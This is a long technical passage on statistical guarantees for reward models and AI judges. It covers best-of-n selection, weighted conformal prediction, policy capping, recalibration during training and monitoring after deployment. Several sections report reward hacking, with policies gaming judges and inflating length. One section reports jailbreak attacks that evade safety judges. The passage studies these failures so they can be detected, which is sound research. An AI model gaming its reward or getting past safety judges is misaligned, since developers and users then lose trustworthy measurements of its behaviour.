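They state this for any bounded true reward, but it holds only if Q turns at most once. Suppose average quality is 0.5 for the lowest 90% of scores, 1 from there to the 99.9th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.999th, and 1 above that. The average quality of best-of-n is then 0.95 at n = 30, 0.06 at n = 5,000 and 0.99 at n = 500,000. Gui and colleagues prove the general result that V(n) has no more turning points than Q. A developer who has tested best-of-n up to some n therefore can't assume that the trend continues beyond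 it.

Whether Q turns down depends largely on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. If no response has an error-free score above 1, a response that scores 10 must have an error of at least 9. When errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the response is almost certainly one of the best. Under a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10. The extreme score is then weak evidence of quality, and as n grows the highest-scoring responses become no better than random ones.

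Selecting the highest-scoring response can be worse than choosing at random if the reward model's errors are largest for bad responses. Gui and colleagues simulated this case and found that the quality of best-of-n responses eventually fell as n increased, even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Such failures were rare when they tested 13 reward models on real data from five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on code, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, best-of-n did worse than choosing a response at random, by 8 to 17 points at n = 32. Ranking accuracy identified the harmful cases about as well as their measure of tail quality did, so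 the tail measure's main advantage is that it also indicates which values of n are at risk.

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm estimates the best n from responses with both a score and a true reward. They tested it on small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, with the larger model standing in for human judgement. HedgeTune finds the peak of an estimated curve, so it has no finite-sample guarantee. An evaluator can get such a guarantee by treating n as a cut-off in Learn then Test, which involves labelling winners at n = 1, 2, 4 and so on, testing the bad-response rate at each size, and stopping at the first failure.

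### Weighted conformal prediction

When labels from the new policy are unavailable, an evaluator can reweight old ones. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for prediction intervals. Let w(x, y) be the likelihood ratio, how much more often the new process produces prompt x and response y than the old one did. It is the product of two ratios:

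w(x, y) = [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × [π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)].

If the prompts have not changed, only the ratio of policies remains. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the misfit of each calibration response, as in split conformal prediction.
2. Give calibration case i the weight wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new), where w_new is the new response's own ratio.
3. Put the remaining weight on an infinite misfit.
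4. Find the smallest misfit at which the total weight reaches 1 − α, and use it as the half-width of the interval.

Suppose we see the n + 1 cases without their order. If nothing has changed, each is equally likely to be the new one. Otherwise, the probability that a given case is the new one is proportional to its likelihood ratio, and the weights match these probabilities. Marginal coverage is then at least 1 − α at every sample size, provided that the draws are independent, the old policy can produce everything the new one does, and people judge a given response to a given prompt as they did before.

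Uneven weights make the sample less informative. A common measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

If 999 of 1,000 cases have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size n_eff is about 4. For best-of-n, weighting by the ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ makes n_eff about (2n − 1)/n² times the actual sample size. At n = 64, 1,000 labelled responses have an effective sample size of about 31, which is another reason to label the responses that best-of-n selects.

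For a policy changed by training, the loss is usually much worse. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new policy makes each of 500 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 40 billion times as likely. Now suppose the tokens are independent and the squared ratio averages only 1.01 over tokens from the old policy. The average squared ratio for a 500-token response is then 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, so 1,000 labelled responses are worth about seven. For a 1,000-token response, the average is about 21,000.

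The coverage guarantee still holds when ratios are extreme, but the intervals become useless. If 1,000 calibration weights add up to 1,000 and α = 0.1, any new response with a ratio above 111 gets an infinite interval. A policy that has moved far from the old one generates many such responses.

Developers can clip large ratios or estimate them with a classifier trained to distinguish old cases from new ones. With equal numbers of each, a response that the classifier considers 80% likely to be new has an estimated ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, prove that estimated ratios keep coverage at or above

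1 − α − d_TV(Q, Q̂),

where Q is the new distribution, Q̂ is the distribution that the estimated ratios imply, and d_TV is the total-variation distance. The estimates must come from data separate from the calibration sample. Clipping raises the effective sample size but moves Q̂ away from Q, so it trades coverage for narrower intervals.

### Average error before and after a shift

The squared ratio also limits how much a reward model's average error can grow. Let e(x, y) be the score minus the true reward. Averaging e over the new policy's responses is the same as averaging w·e over the old policy's, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

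|E_new[e]| = |E_old[w·e]| ≤ √E_old[w²] × √E_old[e²].

E_old[w²] equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two distributions. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use this bound to account for the difference between a reward model's training data and the responses a policy later generates. They also show that √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy at the worst prompt. A developer can use these factors to tell whether new prompts or new responses would reduce the bound more.

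For best-of-64, √(1 + χ²) is about 5.7, so if the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error among selected responses is at most 0.57. For the 500-token policy above, the factor is about 12 and the limit is 1.2, which is larger than any possible error.

The inequality is exact, but neither quantity on the right is easy to measure. Tang and colleagues note that preference labels do not reveal the squared error against the true reward. A sample can miss the rare responses with the largest ratios, which makes the estimate of χ² too low. An evaluator would need an upper bound on χ², but can't get one from a finite sample without a known limit on the ratios.

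### Conformal Policy Control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) imposes such a limit. It starts from a safe policy π₀, whose true risk is at most α, and an optimised policy π, whose risk is unknown. It lets the deployed policy move towards π only as far as labelled data from π₀ can support.

1. For a cap β, define the capped policy by π_β(y | x) ∝ min(π(y | x), β·π₀(y | x)).
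2. Weight the loss on each labelled response by the likelihood ratio between π_β and π₀.
3. Add the largest possible loss, B, with the largest weight that a new response could have, and compute the weighted average.
4. Start with the smallest β and raise it for as long as the average stays at or below α. Use the last β that passes.

The capped policy is nearly the safe policy when β is small and approaches the optimised policy as β grows. To sample from the capped policy, the developer samples a draft from π and accepts it with probability min(1, β·π₀/π), repeating until a draft is accepted. If π makes a response 20 times as likely as π₀ does and β is 5, the developer accepts that response a quarter of the time. This rejection sampling requires no retraining, so the developer can change α later and reuse both policies.

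The main theorem is

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the expected relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 11.8%. Ordinary conformal risk control does not apply here because raising β can move the risk in either direction. The cap helps because a 1% change in β changes the probability of any response by at most about 1%, so the risk cannot jump.

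The guarantee is marginal, and it requires bounded losses, a stable population of prompts, and policies that give positive probability to the same responses. It also requires exact weights, which are infeasible to compute over several rounds of training because they involve every ordering of the data. Prinster and colleagues therefore treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. Because ε is also unknown, a developer gets a well-founded procedure but can't publish an exact risk limit.

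Capping gives a simpler guarantee, without ε or weighted averages. A capped policy is at most β/ψ times as likely as π₀ to give any response, where ψ is the share of drafts that pass for that prompt. If none of 1,000 labelled responses from π₀ is bad, then π₀'s bad-response rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Any capped policy with β/ψ at or below 3.3 for every prompt then has a rate below 1%, by the same argument as for best-of-n. The weighted check in Conformal Policy Control would allow a ratio of about 10 in this example, because its guarantee holds only on average over calibration samples.

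In one of their three main experiments, Prinster and colleagues filtered false claims out of medical answers. This tested their extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise, not the policy cap. The share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test. That comparison favours their method because Learn then Test gives a high-probability guarantee. Their theorem for this setting assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the cut-off, but this loss jumps whenever a claim is dropped.

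The other two experiments tested the cap. In one, a model chose which records to label next in three datasets where some records were off limits. The cap kept violations at the 20% target while the model's prediction error fell. In the other, a language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 tokens for a synthetic test of molecule design. More than 80% of its proposals became infeasible without the cap. With the cap, the share of infeasible proposals followed the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Those limits are very loose by safety standards, and the sequences are much shorter than most chatbot responses, so the experiments do not show how far a cap would let a chatbot's policy move.

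### Recalibrating during training

Policy training changes the responses at every step, so a correction computed at the start goes out of date. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, update the correction as they train, unlike UARM. They avoid token-level ratios by having an AI judge reduce each response to a few features, which they call its judgment state. A scorer predicts the reward from the state, and labelled responses from the starting policy supply the misfits. At each step, the method does the following:

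1. The current policy writes fresh responses to a separate set of prompts.
2. A classifier compares their states with those of the starting policy's responses and estimates the likelihood ratios.
3. Weighted conformal prediction turns these ratios into a reward interval for each training response.
4. The training signal for response i is the average over the other responses j of λ(cᵢ − cⱼ)/(hᵢ + hⱼ + λ), where c is an interval's midpoint, h is half its width and λ is a constant. Comparisons that involve wide intervals count for less.

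On a synthetic task with known rewards, the 90% intervals covered 93% of rewards over the whole of training. Their guarantee requires that a given state imply the same distribution of true rewards throughout. Reward hacking violates this condition because the policy learns to write responses that look correct to the judge but are not. The condition is also less likely to hold in the main experiment, because the labelled prompts were mathematics problems and the unlabelled ones came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. A classifier given only states cannot detect either problem.

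Fresh labels remove the need for that assumption. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi et al., 2026) recalibrates every 50 steps, using the current policy's new responses to 200 held-out questions. The method does not use a reward model, and a program checks the answers instead. It decides how many responses to sample per question, from 2 to 32. On questions with a definite answer, the policy stops sampling when a conformal set built from the answers so far contains only one answer. For a number of samples fixed in advance, the probability of stopping on a wrong answer is at most δ.

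The method chooses among five sample sizes as it runs, so the guarantee for the chosen size requires calibrating each one at δ/5. Fayyazi and colleagues prove this but did not apply the correction in their reported runs. For one model on school mathematics, the initial δ was 0.12, so the uncorrected bound on wrong stops is 60%. They also reused the same 200 questions at every recalibration. Correcting for six recalibrations as well would lower the level to δ/30, or 0.4%, and 200 questions are too few to give an informative threshold there. Measured coverage was much better than these bounds guarantee, and never fell more than 0.2 percentage points below its target at a recalibration.

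A developer could copy the schedule for a reward model, but people would have to supply the labels. To certify with 95% confidence that the bad-response rate is below 1% at all six checkpoints, they would have to label 477 responses at each checkpoint, or 2,862 in total, and find none bad. The certification would not cover the policy between checkpoints.

A guarantee used during training may also limit a different error from the one that matters. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a conformal threshold to reduce the influence of suspicious rewards. The threshold limits how often the method penalises honest responses, but not how often it misses exploits.

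### Measured effects of a shift

Two experiments from late 2026 show how differently calibration can behave when a policy changes. In October, Mittal and Gupta tested a world model, which predicts what a robot's camera will see after an action. They kept the model fixed and used 192 recorded movements of a robot arm. They simulated a change of policy with known likelihood ratios by making large movements more common in the test data and less common in the calibration data. The table shows results for 500 calibration cases and a target coverage of 90%.

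| Distance between old and new distributions | Ordinary intervals | Weighted, estimated ratios | Weighted, ratios clipped at 5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Weighting restored the coverage, and the average interval at the largest shift was only 8% wider than with no shift. However, the conditions were unusually favourable. The ratio depended on a single number, the size of the movement, whereas ratios between two language models depend on every token. The classifier also had exactly the right form to learn the ratio, and the largest ratio was about 20.

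In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured an AI judge's calibration during policy training. The judge estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then trained a small language model against it for 100 steps. They checked all 25,600 training answers against the answer key and found an average gap of 0.074 between stated probability and observed accuracy, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model but took its estimate from next-token probabilities. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to inflate the reward.

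The judge was less well calibrated when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy usually failed. Its average stated probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. They attribute this to calibrating the judge on answers of mixed difficulty, so the change in prompts harmed calibration more than 100 steps of optimisation on the full problem set did. Both work for the company that built the judge, and their results measure particular runs without giving a bound for future ones.

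Differences between the settings explain much of the contrast. Mittal and Gupta deliberately shifted the data towards the movements that their world model predicts worst. The trained policy had to find the judge's errors by itself, with only 100 training steps, a penalty for drifting and a judge about 15 times its size. More than half of its groups of eight answers were all right or all wrong, and those groups gave it almost nothing to learn from.

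The two experiments also measured different things. Interval coverage counts misses on individual cases, while the calibration gap compares averages over many answers with similar scores, so the gap can be small even when there are large errors in the scores of a few highly rated answers. Results also varied by subject. Before calibration, 87% of the mathematics answers that the judge rated above 0.9 were correct, compared with only 74% of the code answers.

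## What the guarantee says about the deployed system, and how to monitor it

Suppose a chatbot writes two responses to each user's first message and shows the one its reward model scores higher. An evaluator could issue the following certificate for the reward model. The example is invented, but the bounds follow from its counts.

| Line | Entry | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | First messages in English, Spanish or Welsh, 1–30 September 2026 | Users in one language start asking for different things |
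| Responses | Two from policy version 7, with its usual settings | A new policy, system prompt or temperature |
| Reward model | Version 3, fixed on 28 August | Any retraining, even if it improves the model |
| Label | Majority vote of three fluent speakers, who must choose one response | New instructions or a different pool of annotators |
| Loss | 1 if the majority's choice does not get the higher score, otherwise 0 | Using the scores for another task, such as filtering |
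| Sample | One pair per prompt, drawn at random within each language | Using these pairs to train or select the reward model |
| Limit | α = 12% in each language, δ = 5% for all three together | Choosing the limit after seeing the errors |

| Language | Pairs | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 78 | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| Spanish | 600 | 49 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
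| Welsh | 400 | 33 | 8.3% | 11.7% |

Each language's bound is an exact binomial bound with a third of δ, so the reward model's error rate is below 11.7% in all three languages unless the sample was unlucky, which happens at most 5% of the time. That 5% applies to each certificate, so a developer who issues one every month for a year could have a 46% chance of issuing at least one wrong bound. If the chatbot answers 100,000 first messages in Welsh a month, there could be about 11,700 cases a month under this bound in which the user sees the response that a panel would have rejected. The certificate still holds if the mix of languages changes, because the overall error rate stays below 11.7% for any mix.

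The Welsh bound is higher than the English bound mainly because the Welsh sample is smaller, so the certificate does not show that the reward model is worse in Welsh. The error rate on Welsh questions about farming could be far above 12%, because the evaluator did not name that group. An individual Welsh speaker may disagree with the reward model more often than a panel does. The certificate does not cover a policy that the developer trains against this reward model.

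### Low reward error and high regret

Regret is the amount of true reward that a developer loses by training against a reward model instead of the true reward. A reward model can have a tiny average error and still cause high regret. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show this with a simple model of training in which the new policy is

π_r(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(β·r(y)).

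Here π is the starting policy, r is the reward model's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. This is the exact solution when the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from π.

Suppose the starting policy gives a bad response 0.1% of the time. Good responses have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the reward model gives good responses 0 and bad ones +1. On the starting policy's responses, its mean squared error is only 0.004. Just 0.2% of random pairs contain a bad response, so this fault would hardly affect a misranking rate either. Training has the following effect:

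| β | Bad responses after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 96% |

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that explains the difference. If h is the true reward and people label responses drawn from a distribution ρ, then

regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r).

The coverage factor C is the largest likelihood ratio to ρ of any policy on a path between the policy trained on r and the policy trained on h. At β = 1, with labels from the starting policy, C is 2.7 and the regret is at most 0.005. At β = 10, C is 957 and the bound on regret is 19. The actual regret is about 1.6, counting both the drift penalty and the bad responses, so the bound is loose but correctly indicates a risk of high regret.

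Low error therefore implies low regret when the labelled sample covers every response that the trained policy might favour. It also does so when the error is small on every response, since the regret is at most 2η if no score is off by more than η. A held-out sample can't show that the error is small on responses it almost never contains. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves lower bounds showing that some form of coverage is also unavoidable when selecting responses. The coverage needed depends on the method. In the analysis of *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), always taking the highest-scoring response requires good coverage of every response that could plausibly come top. A pessimistic rule, which marks down uncertain scores, requires good coverage of only the best response, but is harder to implement.

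Choosing better responses to label can also reduce C. In envelope sampling, which Dandapanthula and colleagues propose, the developer trains a trial policy on the uncorrected scores, draws responses from it and keeps the rarer ones more often. People label the kept responses, and the developer uses those labels to correct the reward model before the real training run. In the example above with 100 different bad responses, suppose each label corrects only its own response. At β = 10, about 1,540 envelope labels are enough to correct all the bad responses with 95% probability. If people instead labeled 71,000 of the starting policy's own responses, the trained policy would still very probably give bad responses more than 70% of the time.

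In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, corrections from envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but those from the starting policy's samples did not. The method's theory assumes a known limit on how far the reward model's score can be from the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that developers usually can't verify this limit.

### How well benchmarks predict trained policies

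Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results fairly well but training results poorly. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 responses per prompt. The models' average performance across seven tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they were built on a different base model from the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used for PPO.

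In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 reward models each. They used a separate reward model in place of the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

They explain this by noting that training mostly raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and that the policy already produces fairly often. Misranking two responses that both score below the average has little effect. Some errors even help. If a mediocre response is common and the best one is rare, the policy can get stuck on the mediocre one, and scoring it too low prevents this. Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version of accuracy that does not count a misranking as an error when the rejected responses all score below the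 policy's average. It usually predicted the results better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

Accuracy also does not measure the size of score differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single number can rank reward models for every policy.

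Reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other's average score collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better policy, and that its resistance to exploitation by the policy mattered more. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer responses when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

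The good results for best-of-n may not carry over to other settings. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) retrained a reward model for image captions on verified outputs of the policy it would be used with. The retrained model chose better captions but had lower benchmark accuracy.

A developer can't rely on the training reward either. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy's rating from the judge it trained against rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The reference judge was also an AI, so the fall does not prove that people would have liked the responses less, but it is a good reason to ask them. A binomial bound on human labels of the trained policy's own responses doesn't depend on how well any of these ratings correlate with human judgments.

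### Severe errors and users who search for them

The certificate counts every misranking equally. If annotators had marked 3 of the 33 Welsh errors as severe, the observed rate of severe errors would be 3/400, or 0.75%, with a 95% upper bound of 1.9%. To report this separate bound, the evaluator has to define severity in advance and include the bound when dividing δ. For harms too rare to appear in 400 pairs, the only practical option is to sample the risky topic directly.

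Training can also make one kind of failure more common while average performance improves. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies against Robometer, a reward model for robot behaviour. The success rate rose, but failures in which the robot handled the wrong object nearly tripled. Under light optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score is above the average for everything the policy does. Wrong-object failures met this condition, but the problem did not show up in the reward model's overall accuracy. A developer can therefore check for such failures before training by comparing each known failure type's average score with the policy's overall average.

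People who search for failures are not a random sample of users. Suppose a reward model filters out harmful responses, and one request in 1,000 gets a harmful response past it. A user who tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse or share the wording that worked. The 0.1% average still holds for ordinary users, but it gives little information about what a determined user can obtain.

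*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how AI judges perform when people attack a model in this way. It used five methods to get four open models to comply with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. People then rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. On a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, four widely used safety judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench judge, for example, was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Changing the judges' cut-offs did not solve the problem. Agreement among the judges was not a reliable sign of accuracy either, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

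These errors changed how attacks ranked against each other. One method tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. In one comparison, this method ranked as the most successful attack, but it fell to last after a correction for false positives.

People rated only responses that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out most plain refusals. Those are easy to classify, so the four judges would do better on ordinary traffic. But they did badly on the disputed responses, which determine how successful an attack appears to be.

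### Replacing the judge

If an AI judge supplied the labels, replacing it changes the loss even when the reward model and the responses stay the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges on four datasets. On the three datasets of paired responses, they compared each judge with the next larger or newer one in its family, which gave 18 comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both between the smallest Qwen3 and the second smallest.

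The order of the responses affected even the more accurate judges, though less than the others. The smallest Qwen3 changed 32% of its verdicts when the two responses were swapped, and the newest MiniMax changed 14.7%. Asking the same judge several times hardly helped, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. With five votes instead of one, the smallest Qwen3's accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

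*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on four benchmarks by changing the layout, wording or length of responses while trying to keep the content the same. None of the judges was reliable on all four benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, layout changes disrupted the judges more than paraphrasing did. But each test used only 10 to 16 items. A judge that passes all 10 items could still have a failure rate of 26%, by the exact 95% bound, so the study is better at revealing weaknesses than at ranking judges.

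An evaluator who replaces a judge should run the new judge on the existing human-labelled pairs, with each pair in both orders, and measure its disagreement with the human labels.

### Monitoring with random human labels

To detect changes after deployment, the evaluator can keep sending random cases from live traffic to annotators. Suppose annotators label 30 random Welsh pairs a week. If the true error rate is right at the limit, a separate test at the 5% level each week has up to a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the accumulated data each week also produces too many false alarms, because an ordinary test is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance.

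A sequential test based on bets, like those described earlier, avoids this problem. To detect an error rate above 12%, the evaluator multiplies the capital after each label by

1 + λ(ℓ − 0.12),

where ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With a stake of λ = 0.75, an error multiplies the capital by 1.66 and a correct ranking by 0.91. The evaluator can check the capital after every label and raise an alarm when it reaches 20 times its starting value, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. This limit comes from Ville's inequality. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, who use such a process to decide when a language model should stop reasoning, emphasise that it holds at every stopping time, including one chosen by looking at the data.

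If the true error rate rises to 20%, the alarm sounds after about 116 labels, or four weeks. If it rises only to 15%, the capital tends to shrink at λ = 0.75, and even with the best stake, about 0.28, the alarm takes about 750 labels, or 25 weeks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare the current risk with the risk before deployment. Let U be an upper bound on the old risk, L_t a lower bound on the current risk after t labels, and ε a tolerance. The alarm goes off when

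L_t > U + ε.

With the certificate's bound for Welsh and a tolerance of three points, the test raises an alarm when L_t exceeds 14.7%. L_t must hold at all times simultaneously, so it is wider than a bound that holds only at one fixed time. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of L_t and the certificate's bound. Unlike a test of exchangeability, this test is not triggered by changes in traffic that do not make the reward model worse.

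Their method also works when the error rate drifts, but it then tests the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent increase. If the error rate is 8% for the first 1,000 labels and then jumps to 20%, the running average doesn't pass 12% until 500 labels later. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at each time point and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then concerns the average time until a false alarm, not the chance of ever having one.

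### Adaptive conformal inference

Where the reward model reports an interval for each rating, the evaluator can adjust the intervals as labels arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this with a working error level α_t. After each label, they update it by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed the rating and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes later intervals wider. Each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

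After T labels, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

The bound holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. If α_t falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so α_t rises again. If α_t goes above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. Therefore α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Summing the updates gives α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses). Since the left-hand side is bounded, the number of misses can differ from αT by only a bounded amount.

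With a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, the permitted difference is 18 percentage points after 1,000 labels and 1.8 points after 10,000. At 30 labels a week, collecting 10,000 labels takes more than six years.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A system could satisfy it by giving infinite intervals for nine responses in ten and an empty interval for the tenth. It could also miss only on Welsh speakers, and miss on all of them, as long as they make up a tenth of the cases. When Gibbs and Candès predicted stock market volatility, the method did much better than this worst case. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, which they chose because ordinary conformal intervals clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

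Later versions react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but they translate into statements about coverage only if the miss rate changes smoothly with the error level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also recomputes past errors with the current model, though its theorem still covers only the long run.

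### Late and selective labels

The update rule assumes that a label arrives after each prediction, but human labels often take weeks. Suppose the chatbot answers 25,000 Welsh messages a week, labelling takes three weeks, and the error rate jumps to 20%. Labels for responses sent after the jump start arriving three weeks later, and the sequential test then needs about four weeks of them to detect the change. By then, users have received about 175,000 responses, roughly 35,000 of them worse than the alternative. Paying for twice as many labels would shorten the wait by two weeks, and removing the labelling delay would shorten it by three.

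A delay in labeling does not invalidate the test if it is unrelated to the labels. But if annotators finish the easy pairs first, the early error rate is too low. The evaluator can prevent this by adding each weekly batch to the test only after the whole batch is labeled.

Selective labelling, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, is a more serious problem. People in that study rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful, or 22% (calculated from the paper's counts, because its text swaps the percentages). This is a useful estimate of how often a flag is right, but it does not cover harmful responses that the first judge missed.

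Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 responses and 110 of those are harmful. If 1% of the other 9,500 are also harmful, the judge has missed 95 of 205 harmful responses, or 46%. Labelling more of the flagged responses would not reveal this miss rate. User complaints would not either, because many people who get a bad response never report it. If 299 randomly chosen unflagged responses were labelled and none were harmful, that would establish only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of unflagged responses are harmful.

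The evaluator can still concentrate on suspicious cases, as long as every case has a known chance of selection. Suppose people label all the flagged responses and a random one in 20 of the others. Each label from the random sample then counts 20 times in the estimate, which makes the estimate correct on average. But each harmful response found in that sample adds 20 to the estimated total, so a valid bound must be wider.

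### Coverage loss after fine-tuning

Developers also update the models themselves, and an old threshold can fail even when accuracy changes little. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five language models on sequences of tasks and kept the conformal thresholds from before training, which targeted 90% coverage. Over seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 5.4. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 92% to 61%, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

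Coverage can change when accuracy does not, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, while coverage depends on whether the correct answer's probability clears a fixed threshold. Suppose the correct answer ranks second with a probability of 30%, and the prediction set includes every answer above 10%. If fine-tuning makes the model more confident in its first answer and the correct answer's probability drops to 5%, accuracy stays the same, but the set no longer contains the correct answer. In one series of runs, the shift in the distribution of misfit scores explained 89% of the variation in coverage loss, while the change in accuracy explained 18%.

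The contrast between coverage and accuracy is sometimes less striking than it looks. In one example, training on an unrelated task cut coverage on a three-way classification task from 87% to 34%, while accuracy barely changed. But accuracy on that task was only 30% before this training, about what guessing would achieve, so it had little room to fall.

Shihab and colleagues' repair is to keep 200 labelled cases per task out of training, score them again after every update and recompute each task's threshold. This reduced the average coverage loss from 20.6 points to 1.5, about what chance variation with 200 calibration cases would produce. The table compares this method with other repairs for Llama-3 8B on the hardest sequence.

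| Method | Coverage loss |
|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 33.1 points |
| Recalibrate on the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Rescale the model's confidence for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| Separate thresholds, 200 cases per task | 1.8 |
| Separate thresholds, 1,000 new cases per task | 1.1 |

Coverage still fell by 22 to 31 points under ten training methods designed to preserve accuracy. The pooled threshold does worse than separate ones for the same reason that overall coverage does not guarantee coverage within each group. The repaired thresholds have the usual marginal guarantee, as long as the held-out cases never influence training.

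This repair works when the developer updates the reward model. The human labels on the certificate's 2,000 pairs are still correct after retraining, so the evaluator can score those pairs again and compute new bounds without paying for new labels. This requires that neither the pairs nor the earlier results on them influenced the retraining. If the developer updates the policy, the stored responses are out of date, and people have to label new ones.
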